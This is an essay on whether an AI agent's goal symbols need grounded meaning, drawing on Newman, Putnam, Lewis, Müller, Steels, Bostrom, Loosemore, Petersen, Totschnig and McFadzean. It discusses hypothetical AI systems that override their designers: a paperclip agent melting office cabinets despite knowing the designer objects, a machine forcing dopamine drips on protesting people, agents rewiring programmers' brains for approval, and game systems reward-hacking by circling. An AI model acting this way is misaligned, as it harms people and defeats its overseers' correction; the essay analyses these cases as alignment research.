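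Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, and goal-models as local but deep. A utility function that counts paperclips can score almost any possible world, but it uses only one simple feature. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how far a given cathedral falls short of the ideal, or what chance of one cathedral would be worth a given chance of another. Ngo suspects these are the wrong questions. He compares the architect to a rocket fixed on a target, which keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

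The structural view can use Ngo's proposal, though he is writing about how agents pursue goals and does not claim that goal-models solve the problem of meaning. A model of a world full of paperclips would include wire, sheets of paper and how the wire holds the sheets, so it would fit far fewer things than a bare count of G0037 would. One comment on *On Goal-Models* compares a preference ordering to a table of a program's inputs and outputs, and a goal-model to the program's source code. Two programs with the same table can compute it in different ways.

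The extra depth may make a goal less useful for choosing between plans. Ngo thinks his picture makes most sense when the agent is already close to its goal. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far away to steer towards it, and must first choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by protecting an identity, such as "I'm a good person". A goal-model might therefore leave it unclear what to do in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas counting paperclips would still settle the choice, though perhaps badly.

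Another comment describes a working example of something similar, decision transformers, which are predictive models trained on records such as Atari games. To choose a move, the program predicts what the player would do next, given that the player eventually wins. It plays fairly well without a utility function. But it does not reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win, and it can treat something that merely accompanies winning as a cause of it. A rich model of a wanted outcome can evidently guide an agent without making it aim accurately at that outcome.

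### The permutation objection

The arithmetic about twenty rules depends on the rules already meaning something. The rule "It is made of WIRE" excludes half the candidates only if WIRE means wire. If WIRE is also just a code, a candidate that fails the rule on one reading of WIRE may pass it on another.

A world with four objects is enough to show the problem. The symbol G names one of them.

| Object | Weight | Length |
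|---|---|---|
| Hole punch | 300 g | 12 cm |
| Stapler | 150 g | 15 cm |
| Ruler | 25 g | 30 cm |
| Paperclip | 1 g | 3 cm |

At first, G could be any of the four objects. If the designer says that G comes last when the objects are ordered from heaviest to lightest, G must be the paperclip. But if the designer replaces "heavier than" with an uninterpreted symbol *R*, and says only that *R* puts the objects in some order and that G comes last in it, G could again be any of the four. *R* could be any of the 24 possible orderings, and each object comes last in six of them.

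Naming the other objects does not help. The designer could say that *R* puts D first, then E, F and G. This describes the order completely, but there are still 24 ways to match the names to the objects, and each makes the description true for some choice of *R*. With ten objects there would be 3,628,800 ways. A bigger world with a longer description therefore has more possible readings, whereas the structural view implies it should have fewer.

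The same trick works for any theory, however complicated. Start with an interpretation that makes the theory true and choose any permutation π of the objects, meaning any way of exchanging them. Every name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and every relation follows the objects to their new places:

$$R^{\pi}(\pi(x),\pi(y)) \iff R(x,y)$$

All the sentences keep their truth values under the permutation, because it reinterprets all the words at once. Exchanging only the codes for "paperclip" and "stapler" in a definition still changes what the definition describes, because that exchange leaves the other words unchanged.

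The mathematician M. H. A. Newman used this objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that related members always correspond to related members. For example, a group of people who know each other can have the same structure as dots joined by lines. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of members can have a given structure, because some relation between the members will always produce it. If we knew only the structure of the world, we would therefore know only how many things it contained.

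A defender of Russell could insist on a real relation instead of an arbitrary list of pairs. Newman replied with four events that he named *a*, α, β and γ. Suppose the structure requires a relation between *a* and each of the others, but no relation among those three. The relation of having names from different alphabets meets this requirement, and it is real but trivial. To exclude such relations, the defender has to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman thought this was impossible if we know nothing about the relations except which things they connect.

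In *Realism and Reason*, Hilary Putnam (1977) made a similar argument about whole scientific theories. He imagined an ideal theory that is complete, consistent and right about every observation, in a world with infinitely many parts. A theorem of logic guarantees that the theory is true in some mathematical structure of the same size as the world. Matching the elements of this structure to the parts of the world gives an interpretation that makes the theory true of the world as well. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that such a theory might really be false. He was attacking a particular kind of realism, and did not mean that our words refer to nothing.

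Zaccarini and Masolo (2025), in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, raise the same problem for formal databases of concepts, which would include Cyc. People who agree about which sentences are true may still connect those sentences to radically different states of affairs, so sharing the database doesn't guarantee that they can work together.

Some reinterpretations shouldn't worry someone designing a goal, because they change what the words refer to without changing what the goal requires. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe a later example of Putnam's that reinterprets the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Whenever a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. In other situations, the words refer to whatever keeps the sentence's truth value the same as before. An agent with the goal of making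 this sentence true would still have to get a cat onto a mat. The four-object example is more worrying, because "make more of whatever comes last under *R*" requires paperclips on one reading and hole punches on another.

### What a few links can do

Newman thought we could avoid this problem by admitting that we know at least one relation directly. He suggested causal proximity, roughly the relation between events that happen near each other or overlap. Knowing the structure would then give us information about the world again. In the four-object example, an agent that can weigh things has a grounded symbol for "heavier than". Given the description, G can then only be the paperclip, although the agent has no separate link to paperclips. A link to one of the objects would rule out fewer readings. If D names the hole punch but *R* remains uninterpreted, six of the 24 readings remain possible,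 and G could be any of the other three objects.

How much each link settles also depends on how regular the structure is. Newman describes four people in a ring, D, E, F and G in order, each of whom knows only the two neighbours. Even if the symbol for "knows" is grounded, there are eight ways to match the names to the people, because rotating or flipping the ring doesn't change the pattern of who knows whom. If D is grounded too, F must be the person D does not know, but E and G could still be swapped until one of them is grounded. A large and irregular structure has few such symmetries, so a few links might settle a great deal, much as a short bilingual text would let someone decipher Armstrong's Linear A encyclopaedia.

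In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) shows how this works in ordinary language. A detective introduces "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain crimes. The description can give the name a referent because the detective's other words already refer to things. A detective who suspects a couple can introduce two names together by describing how the two people are related. The description may include causal relations, and it doesn't have to fit perfectly. Lewis accepts this method for adding words to a language that already has meaning. But he thinks Putnam's argument refutes using it to give a whole language its meaning, because almost any world could then satisfy almost any theory.

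The amended view is much more believable, but it is no longer purely structural. Newman noticed that once Russell admitted one directly known relation, opponents could ask why he should not admit others. For the paperclip agent, the dispute is now partly about how many of its symbols it must be able to connect to the world. Harnad's behavioural test requires the agent to be able to identify everything its symbols refer to, while the amended view lets most of its symbols depend on a few that it can connect to the world.

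The few grounded concepts have to be the right ones. Philosophers of science later extended Newman's argument to theories in which the words for observable things have fixed meanings but the theoretical terms do not. Such a theory can be true as long as it gets the observations right and the world contains the right number of unobserved things. So an agent's concepts of colour and shape might be very well grounded and still put almost no constraint on what "worthwhile" means.

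A reliable link between words and the world can also be useful when speaker and listener share very little conceptual structure. Zaccarini and Masolo imagine someone who says "Zeus is in bad mood" whenever it is about to rain. A listener who does not believe in Zeus, and thinks the world is a simulation, can still learn to expect rain from the remark, as they would from a barometer reading.

### Natural properties and "just more theory"

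Lewis also proposed a constraint on reference that does not depend on links to the senses. Most classes of things are arbitrary, but a few reflect objective similarities and differences. Lewis, developing a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, argued that these more natural classes are better candidates for what our words refer to. He treated this as a matter of degree, so an object consisting of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a possible referent, but a poor one. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances choosing natural referents against making what we say true.

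Restricting the orderings to natural ones would let structure rule out some candidates for G. Suppose the only natural orderings of the four objects are by weight and by length, in either direction. The paperclip comes last from heaviest to lightest and from longest to shortest, the hole punch from lightest to heaviest, and the ruler from shortest to longest. The stapler never comes last, so it is no longer a candidate. If the designer adds that G also comes last in a second, different ordering *S*, only the paperclip qualifies. Without the restriction, the extra sentence would exclude nothing, because every object comes last in six of the 24 possible orderings.

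It is less clear how much Lewis's proposal helps with real paperclips. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural because defining them in physical terms takes a long chain of definitions, and paperclips are presumably about as natural as pencils. The proposal easily rules out "paperclips until Tuesday and hairpins afterwards", but it probably doesn't decide whether a plastic clip counts as a paperclip. Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain. He may also have been arguing partly on Putnam's terms, since he said it would be better to begin with the content of thoughts and then explain language. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Lewis saw the problem as a challenge to his own view.

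Putnam replied to such proposals that a theory of reference is "just adding more theory" (quoted by Abbott and Hauser). If we say that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, Putnam answers that how "causes" gets its referent is as puzzling as how "cat" does. He could say the same of "natural". A permutation that reinterprets every other word can reinterpret these too, and the sentences about reference will still come out true.

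Lewis answered that an interpretation has to obey the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. For example, a programmer who adds the line CAUSES(PAPERCLIPS, G0037) has only added another formula that the permuted interpretation can satisfy. But if the programmer connects a working paperclip detector to G0037, paperclips affect that symbol however anyone interprets the code.

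Lewis admitted that this would not win the debate, because an opponent can always ask how the words in the latest answer got their meaning. But he thought that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". That distinction seems right, at least for machines, though it doesn't establish which constraint gives symbols their meaning. Lewis was confident that some constraint must do so because he found Putnam's conclusion incredible. He was less sure that he had identified the right one.

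Putnam's own solution, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, was to explain understanding by how people use sentences and what would verify them, rather than by a correspondence between words and things. The question of which correspondence is right then does not arise. If the same is true of goals, an agent could understand G0037 by using it correctly, without anything further to settle what the symbol stands for.

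## The view that a goal needs no meaning beyond the behaviour it produces

If an agent uses the symbol G0037 correctly, its designer may wonder whether the symbol also needs a meaning. A thermostat keeps a room warm whether or not its settings mean anything to it. On this view, an agent has the goal of making paperclips if it reliably chooses actions that lead to more of them. Calling one agent's goal "meaningful" and another's "arbitrary" only describes how people feel about the goals, which makes no difference to what either agent does.

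### Goals before meanings

Some of the best support for this view comes from work on grounding, because accounts of how symbols get their meaning tend to assume that the system already has goals. Müller found this assumption even in the proposal meant to satisfy Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantical commitment condition. In a later version, Floridi describes a simple wall-following device whose symbols get their first meanings from internal states that go with its actions. He insists that the device has no goals, built in or supplied from outside.

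Müller replies that without a goal the device isn't trying to do anything, so it can't succeed at anything or use a symbol rightly or wrongly. It then has no more meanings than a sunflower turning towards the sun, which Floridi agrees has none. If the device does have a goal, it breaks the condition. Müller concludes that a system needs goals before its symbols can mean anything, but that goals alone are not enough, since plants and protozoa have goals but no meanings. If he is right, it is a mistake to refuse to credit an agent with a goal until its symbols are meaningful, because the goal has to come first.

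*Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (Müller, 2009) explains why the symbols in a computer need no meaning for the computer to work. It describes a computer at three levels. At the physical level, the states of some parts cause changes in others. At the syntactic level, those states count as tokens, such as 0 and 1, which change according to an algorithm. At the symbolic level, the tokens stand for numbers, words or paperclips. People can interpret the same set of switches as doing logic or as adding binary digits, and the switches behave identically either way.

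Müller argues that a computer does not understand even its instructions, drawing on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with one. A computer only acts in accordance with rules, like a vending machine that takes coins and releases a can.

Müller then argues that such a machine cannot acquire meanings by computation. The word "gold" is causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Only a speaker's desire to refer to the metal makes the connection to the metal the relevant one, and a purely syntactic system has no desires. He suspects that desire is not computational.

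This is a problem for anyone who wants to cite Müller in support. If he is right about desire, the paperclip agent does not desire paperclips either, and has a goal only in the thin sense that a plant has one. But that may be all a designer needs. Müller sets no limit on what purely syntactic machines can do.

### Steels's robots

Luc Steels, who works on robots and the origins of language, thinks machines can acquire meanings of their own. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he accepts that training a robot on labelled examples doesn't show this, because people chose the labels and the examples. His own robots start with no words or colour categories.

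Two robots play a guessing game at a table of coloured samples. One silently picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others, creating a new category if necessary. It then says its word for that category, or invents one from random syllables, such as "wabado", if it has none. The other robot points to the sample it thinks the word describes. If this is the sample the speaker picked, the robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. Otherwise, they weaken the link they used.

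A population of 20 agents learned to guess almost perfectly and came to share a vocabulary. Their colour categories also grew more alike. Agents that only practised telling samples apart learned to do so, but their categories varied much more between agents.

Müller is unimpressed by the robots' "success" and asks to whom it is a success, since programmers chose what would count as winning. In his view, the robots still only manipulate tokens, and "a model of lactation does not produce milk". *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a later review of the field, also identifies unsolved problems, especially how symbols tied to things come to form relations with other symbols.

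Müller's complaint about success is correct, but it supports the view that goals need no meaning. Steels holds that meaning requires at least a task, an environment and an interaction that works towards completing the task. In his experiment, the robots' task was to win a game, and they developed their own colour words. The goal of winning gave those words a use even though nobody had grounded that goal for the robots.

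Müller ends by dividing the grounding problem in two, as the philosopher David Chalmers did with consciousness. The hard problem is how physical processes give rise to meaning. It includes the experience of understanding, and Müller allows that it may be badly posed. The easy problem is how to explain the abilities and functions that go with meaning and reproduce them in artificial agents. He thinks only the easy problem is urgent. For G0037, solving it would involve building an agent that finds, counts and makes paperclips as if the symbol meant something to it.

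### Almost any ranking will do

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the same separation, starting from goals. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom finds some support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so no amount of learning would by itself supply a motive. But the thesis does not depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.

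Bostrom also separates intelligence from reasonableness, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday, and he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at planning, and that others would have to deal with his plans even if his preferences are irrational.

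He admits exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly here, an agent may need to integrate a goal with its decision-making to have that goal at all. A line of code named GOAL that no other part of the program uses is not a goal. Someone who thinks behaviour is enough can require this integration instead of requiring that the goal have meaning.

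Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia entry, supports a stronger claim with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or searching for a plan that would produce a lot. These are questions of fact, so an agent could answer them just as well without being paid, and then carry out the plan expected to produce the most.

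The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent could exist. The strong form is that it need not be less efficient or more convoluted than an agent with a nobler goal, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any agent. For example, people could not make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid.

All the agent needs, then, is a procedure that ranks outcomes and a way of acting on the ranking. This is why renaming PAPERCLIP made no difference to the program's plans. Suppose a programmer gives every outcome *o* a new code σ(*o*), with no two outcomes sharing a code, and carries the old probabilities and scores over to the new codes. If *P′* and *U′* are the renamed versions, then for every action *a*

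$$\sum_o P'(\sigma(o)\mid a)\,U'(\sigma(o)) = \sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Renaming the symbol for a goal doesn't change the expected score of any action, so the agent makes the same choice. Steels describes how this works in a programming language such as LISP, where a symbol is an address in memory that leads to a record. The record includes a "print name" for reading and writing the symbol, and changing that name leaves the address and the rest of the record unchanged. Steels thinks that confusing such symbols with meaningful ones has caused perhaps the greatest terminological muddle in the history of science.

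The renaming has to be consistent. If the programmer changes PAPERCLIP in the utility function but not in the world model, the function has nothing to count. So the test shows that a token's name doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but its connections may affect it a great deal. An agent with an excellent paperclip detector would also behave the same if someone renamed the detector's output in the same way. Since the test gives the same result for grounded and ungrounded symbols, it cannot show that grounding is useless.

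Unplugging the detector would be a better test, and would probably change what the agent does. A defender of the view can accept this. An agent that reliably makes real paperclips must have some working connection to wire and paper, but on this view the connection matters because of what it makes the agent do. Whether it also gives G0037 a meaning is a separate question, and the answer doesn't affect the number of paperclips. The same reply answers Putnam's permutations, which reinterpret the agent's symbols without changing the machine.

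Existing systems offer some evidence that an agent can be competent even if its goal is senseless. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, treats a goal as a pattern in behaviour and looks at reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that someone else has specified. Training can make a system very good at collecting almost any reward, as long as it is not too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex, real-world tasks from an arbitrary reward. He also notes that the final goal of a system trained by other methods is harder to identify.

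*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals but less clearly true of a machine whose reward comes from a programmer, although such a machine also learns mostly what helps it get reward.

A more technical doubt about the strong form comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. According to Arbital, he thinks there is a significant chance that only some tractable goals can remain stable in a powerful agent. Goals defined directly on sensory data might be among them, because the agent could check them adequately when it retrains itself, while goals that serve people might not. If so, what a goal is tied to would affect whether the agent could keep it, and a designer could not treat all rankings alike.

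### Understanding a goal and being moved by it

In a stock example, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. By 2013 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore had objected to such stories, arguing that a machine so confused about happiness would be confused about most other things, and therefore too stupid to be dangerous.

Loosemore developed the objection the following year in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He blames the stories on an assumed design in which explicit symbols stand for things in the world, goals are statements made of those symbols, and a utility function scores the results. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy the weak constraints between them as well as they can. Most of these elements need not stand for anything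 on their own. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he describes "large numbers" of such constraints.

A swarm system's motivation would work the same way as its thinking. Its idea of happiness might involve friendship, consent and what people say they want, so forcing a drip on people screaming in protest would violate many constraints at once. No single definition could override the rest. This resembles the structural view of meaning, except that the structure is supposed to guide what the agent does as well as determine what its symbols stand for.

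Loosemore thinks that even the logical design would not lead to the drip. An intelligent machine would know that its abstract symbols apply to the world only loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it ends its searches early for lack of time. Its programmers could tell it that the drip came from a mistake in its design. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusion as certain while knowing that its reasoning was fallible. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and expects a machine that noticed the contradiction to redesign itself along swarm lines.

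Rob Bensinger had answered Loosemore's earlier statements in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers meant, perhaps better than they did, but denied that this would make it care. He argued that the programmers have to write the first version before it is intelligent, so they cannot use its later understanding to help them. Whatever criteria they give it will then guide how it changes itself.

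*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore's paper, makes the same point about the protests. The machine would listen to them and correctly conclude that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but it would continue because its goal was never to do what they wanted.

The paperclip agent makes the difference easier to see. Suppose it can make 200 paperclips from the wire in a storeroom, or 1,000 by melting down the office filing cabinets. It is 99% sure that its designer would object to losing the cabinets. If its utility function counts only paperclips, the plans score 200 and 1,000, and it melts the cabinets. Becoming 100% sure would change nothing, because the designer's opinion does not enter into the score. Now suppose the function subtracts 5,000 whenever the designer objects. The expected score for melting the cabinets becomes

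$$1000 - 0.99 \times 5000 = -3950$$

and the agent uses the wire. Its understanding of the designer is the same in both cases, but only in the second does that understanding affect what it does.

Loosemore's argument from fallibility therefore seems to confuse two kinds of mistake. If the agent has miscounted the paperclips it will get from the cabinets, its own goal gives it a reason to check. But the agent can fully understand that its designer wrote the wrong goal and still have no reason to do anything about it, so it can keep pursuing that goal without claiming to be infallible.

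Loosemore's claim about swarm designs is harder to dismiss. If the same constraints supply both a system's concepts and its motives, then improving its grasp of happiness might also improve its goal. But this would apply to one way of building a mind, which somebody would have to choose deliberately. Loosemore's only examples of complete swarm intelligences were the world's roughly seven billion people, and even they can understand a purpose without adopting it, as when a tax adviser knows exactly what a law was for and uses the loophole anyway.

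Some philosophers would say that a person who calls an action wrong but feels no reluctance to do it has not really judged it wrong. Dung points out that this offers little protection, because a machine that said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips would still be killing people, even if the theory denied that its moral judgement was sincere. Someone could similarly insist that an agent truly understands "happiness" only if it is moved to promote it. The drip machine would then not understand the word, but it would still predict everything people say and do about happiness.

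Grounding a concept, in any of these senses, does not make it part of the agent's goal. An agent might have a concept of paperclips that meets the conditions set by Harnad, Armstrong and Lewis, and use it only to keep paperclips out of the way while it makes hairpins.

### What the designer still has to choose

If any ranking can serve as a goal, the view gives a designer no reason to choose one over another. Bostrom says that an agent with a given goal may be possible in principle but very hard to build.

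Loosemore proposes that the agent check its plans with the people who built it. Yudkowsky worries that an agent told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks in reply why it would do this before asking permission. A designer could rank checking above efficiency. That seems right, but the designer would still have to specify what counts as asking and what counts as a free answer.

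*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how such a safeguard can go wrong. It describes a hypothetical machine that resets time to avoid futures that score badly. The user has a regret button, and any future in which they press it scores terribly. In one future, a burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the button, and that future scores very well because nobody pressed it.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* has a more modest aim, roughly to build systems that follow instructions safely. The system's motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour then matters most, and its designers have more room for error than if it were pursuing a long-term goal of its own. This aim is sensible, but a system can follow an instruction only if something determines what the instruction means, so the designer still has to deal with meaning.

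New cases raise a similar problem. A working program will do something in every case it meets, but its behaviour so far may fit several rules, as with Armstrong's network trained on black cats and white dogs. The designer could read the rule in hand-written code, but it may be very hard to find in a trained network.

The view also makes it difficult to say that an agent has made a mistake. Suppose an agent built to make paperclips starts collecting photographs of them. If its goal is just whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, its goal may now be to collect photographs, in which case it has made no mistake. Treating goals as patterns in behaviour, as Dung does, helps a little. If the agent threw the photographs away after finding that they could not hold paper, paperclips would be the better description of its goal. But the designer would have to show the agent a photograph to find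 this out, and wanted to know beforehand.

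## The view that every goal must be reinterpreted as understanding grows

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that no designer could write enough detail into an agent's goal to settle beforehand what it will count as a paperclip. The designer would have to specify, for example, whether staples or C-clamps count, and whether a clip counts if it would snap the first time anyone used it or if it is only 20 nanometres long.

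The answers to these questions can matter more than anything else the agent does. A 20-nanometre clip is 1.5 million times shorter than a 3 cm one, so the metal in one ordinary clip could make about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ tiny clips of the same proportions. An agent that counted the tiny clips would get a higher score from a gram of wire than from turning a thousand years of the world's steel production into ordinary clips.

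Petersen's hardest question is whether objects exactly like the clips on people's desks would still be paperclips in a world where the agent had already turned all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, into more of them. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, using up the paper would ruin the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to leave the paper and the people alone. Experience of paperclips doesn't settle the question, because the agent may have handled a million of them, but always in a world with paper. Showing the agent a sample and asking for "things like this" doesn't help either, because someone would still have to say which likenesses matter. Petersen points out that the agent could copy the sample's history, or the dust on its surface.

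If the designer cannot supply the answers, the agent has to work them out, and Petersen finds it puzzling how it could. An agent that changes its final goal for a reason must be appealing to some further standard, which was then its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. He calls this Hume's dilemma. He responds with specificationism, the view that practical reasoning partly consists of making vague goals more specific. The agent looks for coherence among its beliefs and goals, and coherence can guide its reasoning without being another goal. For example, an agent whose goal both demands and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to resolve the conflict.

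Petersen thinks this search would lead the agent to its designers' purposes. A program that can copy itself has no sharp line between itself and its successors, and he argues that, for the same reason, there is none between it and its designers. It would therefore consider why they wanted paperclips and settle on making useful ones. He extends the argument to everyone's goals, and gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. Even that seems high, because a successor shares the agent's goal while a designer has many others, and an agent could coherently treat this difference as decisive.

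He also allows the designer one way out, which is to specify an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, each to a stated tolerance, without mentioning what the objects are for. He concludes that if such a simple goal were enough for a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble".

### Totschnig's argument about meaning

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, denies that technical terms offer an escape. His target is what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent will never change its final goal because it judges every action by that goal, and changing the goal would make achieving it less likely. His reply doesn't require the agent to give anything up. It runs roughly as follows:

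1. An agent understands its goal in terms of its understanding of the world.
2. An agent that learns from experience will change its understanding of the world.
3. Its understanding of the goal may therefore change too, and probably will.
4. Technical terms do not prevent this, because their definitions use other terms, and the whole network rests on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong.

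Even someone who uses the metre relies on a theory about light, vacuums and seconds, because the metre has been defined since 1983 as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second.

Totschnig asks how people today would carry out a goal that mentioned aether or phlogiston. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, which does not exist. Someone with old instructions to collect it could read them as their writers did and conclude that the task is impossible, or try to work out what the writers would have asked for if they had known modern chemistry. Either way, the result is not what the writers had in mind. Totschnig compares the choice between these readings to the long dispute over how to interpret an old constitution.

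The words "maximise the number of paperclips" could therefore stay in the program forever while the agent's behaviour became impossible to predict. The finality argument gives the agent a reason to protect its goal, but that may not prevent this, because the agent will probably see a new reading as a better understanding of the same goal.

Earlier versions of this argument appear in the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that the terms of a theory define one another, so scientists who replace the theory change what the terms mean, and sometimes what they refer to. In Ptolemy's astronomy, "planet" covered the Sun but not the Earth, and in Copernicus's it covers the Earth but not the Sun. An agent with the goal of mapping every planet would have had to change its list after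 adopting Copernicus's theory. This problem is especially serious for structural grounding, because if G0037 gets its meaning only from its place in a web of concepts, any revision of the web could alter the goal.

Most revisions to an agent's understanding of the world would make no practical difference to its goal. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips could discover another moon of Saturn without learning anything about paperclips. Totschnig's argument depends on revisions that affect the goal's own terms, and he admits that his judgement of how far an agent's understanding would shift is "inherently speculative".

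Petersen's question also isn't quite an example of what Totschnig describes. Running out of paper doesn't show that any theory of paper is false. The goal never covered that case, and a designer who had thought of it could have included it. With phlogiston, the goal did have an answer, but it rested on a false belief that no designer could have corrected before someone discovered the mistake.

Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, replies to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She too finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a rigid idea of a paperclip, but isn't convinced that this shows one cannot exist. A utility function scores some measurable quantity, whereas an everyday goal is more abstract. A program that scores objects by a fixed set of measurements might never reinterpret its goal, however much it learned about how offices use paperclips.

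She adds that in some branches of AI a goal is a state to bring about, such as having enough paperclips, rather than a quantity to maximise. An agent that needed 500 paperclips could make ordinary ones and stop, without deciding whether the 20-nanometre kind counts. Petersen's borderline cases are so troublesome partly because his agent's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which gives it a reason to interpret "paperclip" broadly.

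### Whether the agent would still accept the goal

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would understand that goals get their authority from the values they serve, and would adopt only a goal that seemed valid by the values it recognised. It might therefore lose its reason to make paperclips even if its understanding of paperclips stayed the same.

This argument is easier to resist than the one about meaning, though he calls it "incontrovertible". Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can reply that an agent might know that people look for a justification without wanting one itself. Dennis considers an agent that serves a higher utility function and switches to another product once the world has enough paperclips. She expects Totschnig to object that the top of such a hierarchy is still fixed.

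In an ethics blog post about Totschnig's article, Segerdahl (2022) suspects that the whole debate follows an unstated rule that one should project the right human self-image onto future AI. This seems a fair complaint about the validity claim, since an agent that reconsiders what its life is for is very much like a human. It is less damaging to the claim about meaning, which would apply to any learning system whose goal is stated in its own concepts.

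The finality argument also has weaknesses. Dennis points out that no agent can model the world perfectly, so an agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might still do it by accident. A comment on the LessWrong forum discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* suggests that goals may start out unstable and become steadier as agents modify themselves or training reshapes them, because agents with steady goals tend to be better at steering the future.

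### McFadzean's conditionalism

In December 2025, David McFadzean gave the argument about meaning a more formal shape, which he calls conditionalism. McFadzean (2025), in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, a self-published paper that lists the chatbot ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, treats a goal as a finite expression *G*, such as a string of text. It has a value only when the agent interprets it using a world model *M*<sub>w</sub> and a model of itself *M*<sub>s</sub>:

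$$I : (G, M_w, M_s) \to \mathbb{R}$$

Two world models can make equally accurate predictions and still divide the world up differently, so even an agent with the best possible predictions could leave unsettled what *G* refers to. McFadzean concludes that no amount of intelligence, learning or reflection guarantees a fixed final goal. An agent that has one must be relying on something extra, and he suggests a privileged ontology or an external anchor for reference.

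That result is modest, because a goal may be stable without a guarantee that it will be, and grounding it in the world would be one way to keep it stable. A plain-language version, *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), goes further, stating that goals cannot be stable. Its example is the goal of curing cancer, which it says changed after 1950 as researchers found that cancer was hundreds of diseases. But doctors in 1950 already knew that leukaemia was different from a lung tumour, and the discovery seems to have made the goal harder to reach without changing it. Someone who wanted to rid patients of cancer in 1950 would want the same kinds of patients cured today, even if that took hundreds of treatments.

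McFadzean takes the boldest step in *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), posted three days earlier, where he argues that "harmful objectives dissolve under reinterpretation". In his view, an agent that understood why people asked for paperclips would also see when the request no longer applied, and it could not choose a more convenient reading without deceiving itself.

None of this follows from the claim that meaning depends on interpretation. That claim is equally true of helpful goals, so if it undermined the goal of turning everything into paperclips, it should also undermine the goal of serving humanity. And, as Bensinger argued against Loosemore, an agent can understand its designers' purpose without adopting it. The point about self-deception also fits badly with his later paper. If several readings of a goal are compatible with equally accurate predictions, an agent can pick the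 convenient one without believing anything false. For example, an agent that decides to count 20-nanometre clips as paperclips may know exactly how small they are.

### How "water" kept its reference

The main reply to Totschnig is that a new description often describes the same thing. *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* explains that critics thought changes of meaning threatened the idea that scientific knowledge grows, to the extent that reference changed too. In the 1970s, Kripke and Putnam argued that reference can stay constant while beliefs change.

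Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what each called "water". Yet Putnam holds, in a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, that "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth in 1750, just as it did in 1950. Since the speakers' thoughts were the same, the difference must come from the liquid around them.

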